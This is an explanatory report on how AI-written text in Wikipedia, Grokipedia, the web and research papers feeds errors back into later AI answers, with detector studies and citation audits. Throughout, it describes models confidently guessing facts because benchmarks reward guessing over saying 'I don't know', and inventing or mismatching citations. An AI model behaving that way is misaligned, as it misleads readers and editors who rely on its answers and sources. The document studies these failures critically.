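# How AI-generated text in shared knowledge archives affects the accuracy of later answers

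## How does AI-written text become a source for later answers?

A shared archive is a store of text or code that many people and AI systems read from and add to. Examples include Wikipedia, PubMed (which indexes biomedical papers), GitHub (where programmers publish code), and the web as a whole. Since late 2022, large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, have written or revised a growing part of what these archives hold. These models also draw on the archives for their answers, so an answer, right or wrong, can enter an archive and later be used as a source.

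AI-written text can become a source when someone publishes a model's answer and another model later finds it. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Suppose someone writing a short biography of Kalai asks once, gets 15 June, and puts it in the article. A year later, a reader asks another model, which searches the web, finds the biography, and answers "15 June" with a link. The cited biography does contain that date, but the date is still the first model's guess.

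### How a model learns from an archive, and how it reads one

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the pick is random, one question could produce three different dates.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a huge collection of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers little by little so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Training leaves only these numbers, with no index of the documents. Druck and Smith (2026) point out in *RAG Collapse* that a model answering from training alone cannot trace its answer to a particular page.

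Cleaner training text would help, but it would not remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing how well a model produces statements with how well it sorts given statements into valid and false ones. If a model's probabilities match its training text reasonably well, its error rate when producing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, and it will also produce wrong dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only this training to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text was correct.

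Developers then train the model further to make it useful, and at that stage they could teach it to admit ignorance. But most of the tests they use give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so models score better by guessing. This matters for archives because models are weakest on facts that appear only once in the training text, and errors about those facts are the hardest to catch because probably few other pages could contradict them.

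Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model text from the archive when a user asks a question. A retriever, the part of a search system that picks and ranks documents, finds some pages. The software gives the model their text along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Developers added search to chatbots to reduce invented facts and to bring in news from after training. Search also makes each answer depend on fewer sources. A model trains on text from much of the internet, whereas a RAG answer may rest on ten passages, so a single bad page can strongly affect it.

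### Three routes back into answers

In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) present a single theoretical model of the feedback loop, in which AI-written text can reach later answers through training, retrieval and people.

Training is a slow way for AI-written text to reach later answers. Developers train new models on recent copies of the web, which include whatever earlier models wrote unless someone filters it out. A wrong birthday on one page among billions will probably have little effect on a new model, but an error that many pages repeat is more likely to affect it. Over several generations of models, training on model output can also cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

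A chatbot can retrieve AI-written text without being retrained. Once a search tool has indexed the biography, every chatbot that uses the tool can cite it. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions and ran them through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector. It labelled 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. These figures are not corrected for the detector's mistakes, and most of the questions were of the type "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", where marketers compete for a mention. For more general advice questions, the June figure was 27.5%. ChatGPT clearly cites AI-written pages often, though these figures don't measure how many of the pages contain errors.

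People can carry AI errors into an archive, and detectors of AI-written text cannot catch these errors because a person wrote the entry. For example, a student may read an AI-written article or ask a chatbot a question, then later repeat the AI's error in an encyclopedia entry written from memory. In Nettasinghe and Zhao's model, people learn from both the archive and AI answers, and what they learn affects what they contribute next. This can also improve the archive, because accurate AI answers raise human skill in their model.

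### Citogenesis, the human version

Long before LLMs, a claim in an archive could become the basis for its own citation. Randall Munroe named this pattern in his November 2011 xkcd webcomic *Citogenesis*. In the strip, someone types into Wikipedia that future US Energy Secretary Steven Chu designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project. A rushed journalist looks Chu up and repeats the claim in a news story, which then becomes the citation for the Wikipedia claim.

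The same thing happened with the Casio F-91W, a cheap digital watch. In 2009, someone entered 1991 as its release year in the watch's Wikipedia article, and a BBC article repeated that year in 2011. The watch came out in 1989, the year still given on Casio's product page, *F-91W watches*. People who checked primary sources always found 1989, but the wrong year was hard to remove because Wikipedia editors usually treat the BBC as a reliable source. They restored the correct year only in 2019, after the American television station KSNV reported on the mix-up and gave them a source to cite for 1989.

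A date on Wikipedia was off by two years, and the error lasted ten years because of a sensible rule. Wikipedia asks for published sources because private knowledge is hard to check, but the rule fails when the published source copied from Wikipedia. Editors had no record of where the BBC got its date.

### What changes when a model does the writing

A person had to enter the watch error, and a journalist had to repeat it. An LLM can write both the false date and the article around it within seconds and for very little money. Druck and Smith expect AI-written text to make up a growing share of the web because of this low cost.

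By August 2026, about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web snapshots, contained text that a model had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study ran two AI detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026. It used the snapshots from before 2022, when hardly any pages could have contained AI text, to estimate how often the detectors raise false alarms. The share of pages with AI text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. The 24% includes careful articles that their writers asked a model to polish as well as pages that nobody read before publication, so it shows how widespread AI writing is but very little about how accurate it is.

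AI text is also more common on less prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them. In the top group, a few hundred domains that include WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages held AI text. In the bottom group, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, 27.5% did. The gap barely changes after they adjust for differences in language, text length and type of domain. A reader who keeps to well-known sites is therefore less likely to encounter AI text, but the only page that answers an obscure question may belong to a hobbyist or a small business.

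The style of a page is a poorer guide to its reliability than it used to be. People who don't know a subject well often show it with a misspelling or a vague phrase. LLMs seldom misspell words, and their guesses tend to be precise. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "September 30" when the honest answer would be "Sometime in autumn".

AI models' wrong answers can differ from one another. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. When Kalai's group asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, Meta's model, for the title of his doctoral dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. If guesses like these are published, a reader who compares two pages will notice that they disagree. It is worse when one of the guesses lands on a page that many models retrieve, because the models can then all give the same wrong answer, and comparing them no longer helps.

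### Four measures of accuracy, and a worked example

Whether AI-written text makes results worse depends on the measure. Archive quality is the share of items in an archive that are correct. Retrieval accuracy is how often the documents found for a question contain the correct answer. Answer accuracy is how often the final answer is correct. Answer diversity is how much a system's answers differ in content when someone asks it the same question repeatedly.

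Archive quality, retrieval quality and answer accuracy can move in different directions. Ten thousand bad pages will lower an archive's quality but won't affect answers if no retriever ranks them highly. Even when a retriever finds the right page, the model may follow a wrong one retrieved with it. More diverse answers are not always better either. Druck and Smith asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times for the best current streamers on the video site Twitch, gave it the same six web pages each time, and got ten different answers. That variation seems reasonable for a question of taste, but a question about someone's birthday should get the same correct answer every time.

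Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, saw some of these quantities separate in a controlled experiment. They added AI-written articles, in the style that websites use to rank well in search, to a pool of documents until these made up 67% of it. The exposure share, meaning the share of AI-written documents among the search results actually shown, came out at over 80%. Answer accuracy stayed stable all the same. Someone who watched only the answers would have missed that their sources had changed almost entirely. (Exposure can outrun the archive in this way if a retriever has a source bias, a tendency to rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning.)

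Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Take an archive of 1,000 human-written items, of which 90% are correct, and add 1,000 AI-written items, of which 80% are correct. Archive quality falls from 90% to 85%. If search shows AI-written items 70% of the time, then what readers see is correct in

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%

of cases. This assumes that search picks blindly within each group; a retriever with some preference for correct items would do better. The loss has two ingredients, the ten-point gap in correctness and the exposure share, and if the gap closes, the exposure share stops mattering for this sum. The archive has also gained something. It now holds 1,700 correct items where it used to hold 900, and for a question that no human item covered, a text with an 80% chance of being right may well be better than nothing.

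This calculation doesn't account for copying. Suppose a model reads three documents, each with an 83% chance of being correct, and goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of the three will be right about 92% of the time. If all three derive from a single earlier answer, the majority will be right only 83% of the time, however many copies the model reads. Two archives with equally accurate documents can therefore lead to answers of different accuracy, depending on how many of their documents share an origin.

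If the AI-written items are instead 95% correct and everything else stays the same, archive quality rises to 92.5%. At an exposure share of 70%, 93.5% of the items readers see are correct, so a retriever that favoured AI text would improve the accuracy of what they read in this case.

Theoretical models differ on whether AI text can be more accurate than the archive it joins. Nettasinghe and Zhao set answer accuracy equal to archive quality multiplied by a factor for the language model's skill, which is always below one. In their equations, AI text therefore always lowers the archive's average accuracy. This simplification is reasonable for a language model that repeats what it finds. It fits less well where the model can pick out the better sources, redo a calculation or run the code it has written, or where an editor removes its worst work before publication.

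## How much AI-written text has entered encyclopedias, and what errors does it bring?

Volunteers can correct or delete anything on Wikipedia, so it is a good place to see how much AI text gets past human editors. A page's edit history shows who added a sentence but not whether a model wrote it, so researchers have to estimate the amount from the writing itself. Some run detectors on whole articles and count the ones that look AI-written, which produced an estimate of about 5% of new English articles in August 2024. Others track how often certain words appear across tens of thousands of pages, which produced an estimate of about 1% of the text in some subject areas at the start of 2025.

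### Counting articles with detectors

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, examined 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. To detect AI-written text, they used GPTZero, whose workings are secret, and Binoculars, an open tool. Binoculars measures how poorly one LLM predicts each word of a text, then divides this by how poorly that LLM predicts a second LLM's predictions for the same text. A low ratio means the text is about as predictable as a model's own writing.

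Like Visokay and colleagues, Brooks and colleagues used text from before LLMs were common to account for false alarms. They set each of their two tools to flag about 1% of 2,965 articles from before March 2022. At that setting, GPTZero flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%. Subtracting one percentage point for false alarms leaves 4.36%. They treat this as a lower bound because they could not tell how many AI-written articles the tools missed.

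Comparing the two tools also gives a partial check on their results. Binoculars flagged 96 of the new articles, including 45 of the 156 that GPTZero flagged. If the flags were independent, about five articles would overlap by chance. The tools never flagged the same old article, and any flag on an old article was presumably a mistake. So the 45 shared flags are very likely correct.

Brooks and colleagues then checked the history of those 45 articles. Eight were advertisements. One described an English country estate, which was for sale at the time, and its supposedly notable former residents. Its references were dead links, apart from a town council page that didn't mention the place. Another eight articles pushed a political view. A single user wrote five of these, about Albanian history, and had also changed the outcome of a conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory". But some of the 45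 were well-sourced articles by people who seemed to know their niche, such as snakes or fungi, and used an LLM to write it up. Translation can also trigger a detector. Binoculars flagged 57 Italian articles that one prolific contributor had translated from French. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence about an article's accuracy.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses word frequencies across the encyclopedia, rather than classifications of single pages, to estimate how much text LLMs have written or edited. LLMs overuse certain words, such as "crucial" and "additionally". If many contributors use LLMs, those words should become more common, and a larger increase implies that LLMs have written or edited more of the text.

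Huang and colleagues first measured how strongly an LLM favours each word. They took Featured Articles, which Wikipedia's editors have picked as the encyclopedia's best, in their versions of 1 January 2022, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini revise the opening sections. If a word appears 200 times per million words in the originals and 300 times in the revisions, its rate of change, r, is 0.5. For the word's normal frequency in ordinary pages, f, they averaged the 2018, 2019 and 2020 versions. If an LLM has since revised a share η of the text, the word's frequency should now be

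f × (1 + η × r)

Suppose the word used to appear 200 times per million and now appears 202 times. Then 202 = 200 × (1 + 0.5η), and η is 2%. A single word could become more common for many reasons, so Huang and colleagues used least squares to find the η that best fitted many words at once. This gives the most weight to common words that the LLM strongly favours or avoids.

Language also changes without AI. To correct for that, the researchers made the same calculation for 2018 to 2022, when AI influence was close to zero, and fitted a straight line to the results. They kept the sets of words for which the line fitted well and stayed nearly flat. Then they extended the line to 2023–2025 and counted only the excess over it as AI influence. They repeated this for eight subject categories, the smallest being philosophy with 31,132 articles and the largest computer science with 55,121.

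By January 2025, the excess was about 1% in some categories, though this figure is rough because other choices of words and texts gave different estimates. It also treats GPT-4o-mini's word use as typical, so the count could miss some text from models that overuse different words. Most other features of style that Huang and colleagues tracked, such as sentence length, had shifted in the same direction as when an LLM revises text, but the share of sentences in the passive voice had not.

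### Why 5% and 1% can both be right

Brooks and colleagues counted articles from a single month, whereas Huang and colleagues counted everything in a category, most of it written before ChatGPT existed. Suppose articles created since late 2022 make up 5% of an encyclopedia, and AI wrote 5% of those. AI-written new articles would then be only 0.25% of all pages. On these invented but plausible numbers, most of Huang's 1% would have to come from edits to older articles or from error in the estimate.

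The same thing happens on the wider web. Pew Research Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in a sample from July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's launch the share was 35%, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. (Visokay and colleagues' 24% is probably higher than Pew's 10% because it also counts lighter AI editing.)

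Light editing also makes AI text harder to measure on Wikipedia. Brooks and colleagues used GPTZero's probability that AI wrote an entire article, so their method would usually miss a human article with a few AI-polished paragraphs. Word frequencies reflect such edits but don't show which articles contain them. An η of 1% could mean that, in every hundred pages, an LLM rewrote all of one page or a tenth of the text on each of ten.

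At a false positive rate of 1%, nearly a fifth of GPTZero's flags on new articles are wrong. In a collection where only 1% of pages were AI-written, about half of its flags would be wrong. The word-frequency method doesn't flag individual pages, but it counts any human drift towards LLM vocabulary as AI text, including when people pick up words like "crucial" from reading chatbots. The trend line removes such drift only if human style kept changing after 2022 as it had before. For an estimate as small as 1%, a slight departure from that trend could make a large difference.

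### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Newer counts cover narrower groups of contributors, but they use a better detector and have people read the flagged text. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and other newcomers to edit, brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). In 2025, its staff used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 (5.8%). None of these predated ChatGPT, and the flagged share rose each term.

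In autumn 2025, Wiki Education began automatically emailing participants a warning whenever the AI detector Pangram flagged their text. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the flagged share of student work had peaked that spring and then fell to just above 10%. Much of the flagged text stayed in private drafts. In the autumn term, only 5% of participants set off an alert on a live article, compared with the 25% that staff had expected from the earlier trend. Other newcomers don't get these emails, so these later figures are weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole. There are also signs of AI text from other sources. Some students set off the detector because they had copied a section from an existing Wikipedia article to work on, and the section was already AI-written.

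The AI-text detector Pangram seems to raise very few false alarms on article prose. When a research team ran students' edits from 2015 up to ChatGPT's launch through it, without dates, it classified all of them as human. It was less reliable on bibliographies and outlines. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a test by Jabarian and Imas in which Pangram also missed almost no AI text, even after "humanizer" tools had disguised it. But Wiki Education, which receives in-kind support from Pangram, says it has no good way to assess what the tool misses. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on tasks that resemble real Wikipedia editing, such as continuing a half-written paragraph, and concluded that most remain unreliable on such tasks.

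Even good detectors estimate the overall share of AI-written text more reliably than they classify individual pages. When Pew Research Center compared two versions of the detector Pangram on the same web pages, the versions agreed in 96% of cases. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.61. The two versions still gave similar overall percentages of AI-written pages.

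Encyclopedias can also cite AI-generated text. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references and footnotes on Wikipedia link to 2,187 of these sites. *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026) describes a moderation tool that Next and Wikimedia France, the association that supports Wikipedia in France, are developing in response. Next classified whole sites rather than individual pages, so humans may well have written some of the cited pages. Still, these links could increase citogenesis, in which Wikipedia cites a source that took its claim from Wikipedia.

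### Real sources that don't contain the claim

Wikipedia requires that a cited source contain the claim it is cited for. About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 flagged articles against this rule. Only 7% of the articles, about a dozen, had invented sources, far fewer than the staff expected. More than two-thirds had an error that is harder to see, plausible sentences citing real and relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed the check.

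A claim that fails this check may still be true, so the audit doesn't measure how many claims were false. It also covered only articles that Pangram had flagged, so it can't show how much worse they were than articles by human beginners, who surely misattribute claims too. But "nearly every cited sentence" failed, and it would be surprising if careful human work came close to that rate.

Models have improved since many of these articles were written. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, told a panel in September 2026 that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources. But *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, 2026) quotes Ross as saying that linking a particular claim to a particular source "is where AI usually completely breaks down". Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College and sets Wikipedia assignments, told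 the same panel that every flagged text had failed the check somewhere. These are the impressions of two people, though both have read a lot of flagged text.

A mismatched citation is in one way worse for later answers than an invented one, because it is harder to detect. Anyone who looks up an invented source can find that it doesn't exist. With a mismatched citation, the link works and the title fits the topic, so a chatbot or a hurried editor has little reason to doubt the sentence. To find the error, someone has to read the source, which may be a long book or in another language.

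Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which has searched Wikipedia for AI text since 2023, have found passages that cite real but irrelevant sources. In an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*, AI-written passages cited German and French references that were off topic, and the French one was about a different species, according to the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*. The group has also found cruder errors, including fake sources, according to its co-founder Ilyas Lebleu in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Wikipedia editors publish new guide to help readers detect entries* (2025). Because the group collects examples rather than sampling articles at random, its cases show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

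At first, volunteers could spot the worst AI-written articles by their stock phrases. Lebleu told 404 Media for *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that they had found these phrases by asking ChatGPT for similar texts and noting which ones it used often. But AI edits can also read well. *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias* (Bayer and Bri, 2026) reviews an experiment in which participants judged AI edits to be more neutral and more fluent than human ones. Such edits benefit an encyclopedia if they preserve the facts, but they don't always do so. When Huang and colleagues had LLMs revise news articles, some of the revisions lost details that a RAG system needed.

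AI translation can add false details to an article that was accurate in the original language. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* describes such cases in the work of OKA, an organisation whose translators use LLMs. OKA now has its translators run each finished draft through a second model to look for omissions and discrepancies, and says early results are good. This is easier than checking an article against dozens of sources, because the second model can compare the draft with the original text. English Wikipedia's March 2026 guideline also treats translation separately, banning text from chatbots but still allowing AI-assisted translation and light copyediting.

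### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI

On 27 October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles come from its LLM, Grok. Within three days of the launch, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly all of those available. Of these, 56% carried a licence notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, along with a public log of Grok's changes. In late November xAI replaced this version with a substantially different one, which also lets readers propose edits.

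To measure how much Grok had taken from Wikipedia, Triedman and Mantzarlis split the articles in both encyclopedias into overlapping pieces of 250 tokens. They used a language model to convert each piece into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists for articles on the same topic. Similarity averaged 0.90 for articles with a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia and 0.77 for the others, where 1 is a perfect match. Some articles without a notice still contained passages copied word for word. Makowska and Bayer (2026) point out in *Art museums on Wikidata; comparing three comparisons of Grokipedia and Wikipedia* that the Grokipedia entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India even repeats Wikipedia's typo, "Commissioned on 1996". Because the text was copied, agreement between the two entries doesn't confirm that either is correct, which matters more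 now that chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia.

The two encyclopedias differ more in their sources. Wikipedia's editors keep a list that rates often-cited sources, and Triedman and Mantzarlis applied it to both:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
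| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia does better than Grokipedia on academic ratings of news sites as well as on Wikipedia's own list, where an advantage is expected. By the academic ratings, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations went to better-rated sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also had 180 citations to sites such as the white nationalist forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site InfoWars, while Wikipedia had none. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite.

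A team at Davis got around that gap by having an LLM sort every citation by type. The latest version of their study, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), compares 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles and another 200 pairs on core topics, which the team collected in September 2026. Grokipedia had the lower share of academic sources in 69% of the heavily edited pairs and 88% of the core-topic pairs. It also cited fewer sources per thousand words in both groups. Triedman and Mantzarlis, however, counted almost twice as many citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia overall. The two findings are probably compatible. Citation density varies much less between articles on Grokipedia, so it may cite less than Wikipedia where Wikipedia's editors have worked hardest and more where they have done little.

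None of these comparisons measured how many of Grokipedia's statements are false. A weaker source can still be right, and articles can misreport excellent sources, as Wiki Education's audit showed on Wikipedia. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of Grokipedia's sentences against both their sources and the facts.

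## How does AI-written text affect the reliability of the research literature?

Research papers are among the sources that encyclopedia editors and chatbots trust most. In some fields, LLMs now help with most new papers, and their effect on accuracy depends on how authors use them. Having a model fix the English leaves an archive about as accurate as it was, provided the author checks that the meaning hasn't changed. False items enter the archive when someone with hardly any research to report has a model write the whole paper, or when a researcher with a sound result lets a model supply a detail, typically a reference, that turns out to be invented.

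### How many papers LLMs have helped to write

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) estimated that more than 10% of all papers published in 2024 contained LLM-assisted text. Gray's first estimate, for 2023, was between 1.15% and 1.63%. Kobak and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024. All these figures come from counting words that LLMs overuse, and all are probably much too low.

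Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, use the word "these" to show how one word's excess frequency can understate the share of LLM-edited abstracts. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 33%. Kobak's earlier method would take the 17-point gap as the minimum share of LLM-edited abstracts. But 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, so an LLM could only have added the word to the other 67%, and 17 out of 67 is 25%. That estimate is still too low if some LLM-edited abstracts don't contain "these". The team therefore pooled many marker words, until almost any LLM-edited text would contain at least one. In simulations with a known share of LLM-edited text, this method came within two percentage points of it.

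They applied it to 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives comparable figures for astronomy, and *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) covers engineering abstracts.

| Field and text | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
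|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine, full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Biomedicine, abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Astronomy, papers | 20% | 54% | 87% (first half of 2026) |
| Civil and environmental engineering, abstracts | 15% | 27% | – |

The figures in the rows come from different methods, so small differences between them mean little. A more cautious calculation for the engineering abstracts gives 19% for 2025. The astronomy figure for that year could be up to 26 points too low.

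A paper counts towards the 89% if an LLM was used on any part of it. In random 255-word passages, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods sections, where authors describe what they did. In 2025, use was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest of the world. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the use is language help, which is a real benefit to people who have to publish in a second language. But word counts can't distinguish a polished paper from an invented one, so the 89% is very little help in estimating how many papers are wrong. Word counts also can't fully distinguish LLM use from authors picking up an LLM's vocabulary, though the team thinks this effect is small.

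### How a model invents a reference

A model writes a reference the way it writes anything else, one likely token after another, and nothing in that process checks whether the cited work exists. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, examine one such reference. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but the details fit together. Schleider has published on single-session interventions, the other two have written papers with Schleider, and the volume number given, 18, is plausible for 2022. Even the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give each paper, starts the way that journal's DOIs do.

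Models also garble real references, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes from inventing them. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental-health disorders. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were invented, and 45% of the rest contained errors, often a wrong DOI. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who works on spotting fabricated papers, found that a dental journal had cited something resembling one of his preprints (papers posted without peer review) as an article in *Nature*. A co-author of the dental paper traced the mistake to a ChatGPT suggestion and said it did not affect the conclusions. The journal has since corrected the mistake.

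Search tools built for academics can largely prevent invented references. The librarian Aaron Tay describes one method in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025). The software attaches an identifier to each passage it retrieves, and the model cites a passage by writing only its identifier. Ordinary code then checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document and fills in the authors and title from the database. The model therefore cannot invent a reference, although it can still misreport what the paper found.

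### What audits of published papers found

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked 17,842 papers from three leading language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Software compared cited titles with databases and flagged 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked these by hand and found that 295 contained an invented reference. Of these, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

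Nine in ten of the flagged papers were false alarms, so the manual check is important. False alarms were also common in computing education papers, where *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that only 30 of 464 suspicious references were invented, all of them in recent papers.

Estimates also depend on what counts as an invented citation. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports 100 invented citations in 53 (about 1%) of the 4,841 papers that the company GPTZero scanned from 2025 for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem found at least two likely invented references in roughly one in twenty papers from the same conference. The rates may differ partly because they also count real titles with substantially wrong author lists, and because GPTZero's staff confirmed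 each case by hand. Both teams agree that these references got past expert reviewers.

Conferences in computing could be unusual, since their authors adopted LLMs early. Naddaf and Quill's team, working with the company Grounded AI, screened more than 4,000 publications that five large publishers released in 2025, covering all subjects. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65, or about 1.6% of all those screened, had at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. If the same rate held for all of the year's roughly 7 million publications, more than 110,000 would have such references.

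In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real works are missing from every database, so the team measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before LLMs. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), 0.21% on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most were scattered thinly across otherwise normal papers, which is evidence against a few fraudsters producing nearly all of them.

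Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, found only 4,046 invented references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 in the same archive for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* count is probably lower mainly because the team checked only references with a PubMed number. An article that doesn't exist has no such number, so the team could count an invented reference only if it carried another article's number. Their cases are more certain, since reviewers agreed with 91% of a sample, while Zhao's estimate could include some real but obscure works. The true total is probably much nearer to Zhao's estimate. Both teams found a sharp rise from mid-2024. In the *Lancet* data, the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

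Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent citations submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. But Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers catch most of them. These findings can both be true because Zhao's team could only follow preprints that a journal accepted, so they measured how rarely anyone fixes a reference in an accepted paper. Journals may still reject many of the worst manuscripts outright.

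### How an invented paper comes to look real

Once a false reference is in print, other authors can copy it, and a citation index can turn it into a record. Tay explains how this happens in Google Scholar. The search engine scans the reference list of each paper it covers and tries to match every entry to a document in its index. If there is no match, it may create a stub marked "[CITATION]", with a title, authors and a running count of citations but no text. These stubs are useful for old books that nobody has put online, but an invented paper can get one too, and each author who trusts the stub and cites it raises the count.

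One paper that Sakai and colleagues examined in their own field cites "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, but Google Scholar has an entry for it and at least one other paper cites it. The researchers who cited it could have copied the entry in good faith without ever using an LLM, so Sakai and colleagues argue against penalising authors for a false reference alone.

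Chatbots with web search can also mistake citations of a nonexistent paper for evidence that it exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. It answered that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. This is another case of citogenesis, with a reference list in the role of the BBC article. A paid version sometimes found a social media post by the supposed authors saying that the paper was fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the question.

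People were copying false references long before LLMs. Some of the papers citing Tay's example are dated 2019 and 2021. *The mystery of the phantom reference* traces another nonexistent paper to a sample reference in the publisher Elsevier's instructions for authors. By October 2017, the Web of Science index listed 398 citations of it. Authors apparently left the sample in their reference lists or copied it from others. LLMs add many more false references for people to copy.

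Copying also weakens the audits. Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite the same title, so they will miss an invented paper once enough papers have cited it. They already see a growing number of entries that exist only as citations. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar limit the damage because they appear to show only references that they can match to a known work.

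### Papers with little research behind them

A paper with an invented reference can still have sound findings. Mass-produced papers are a more serious threat to archive quality because their findings may be worthless.

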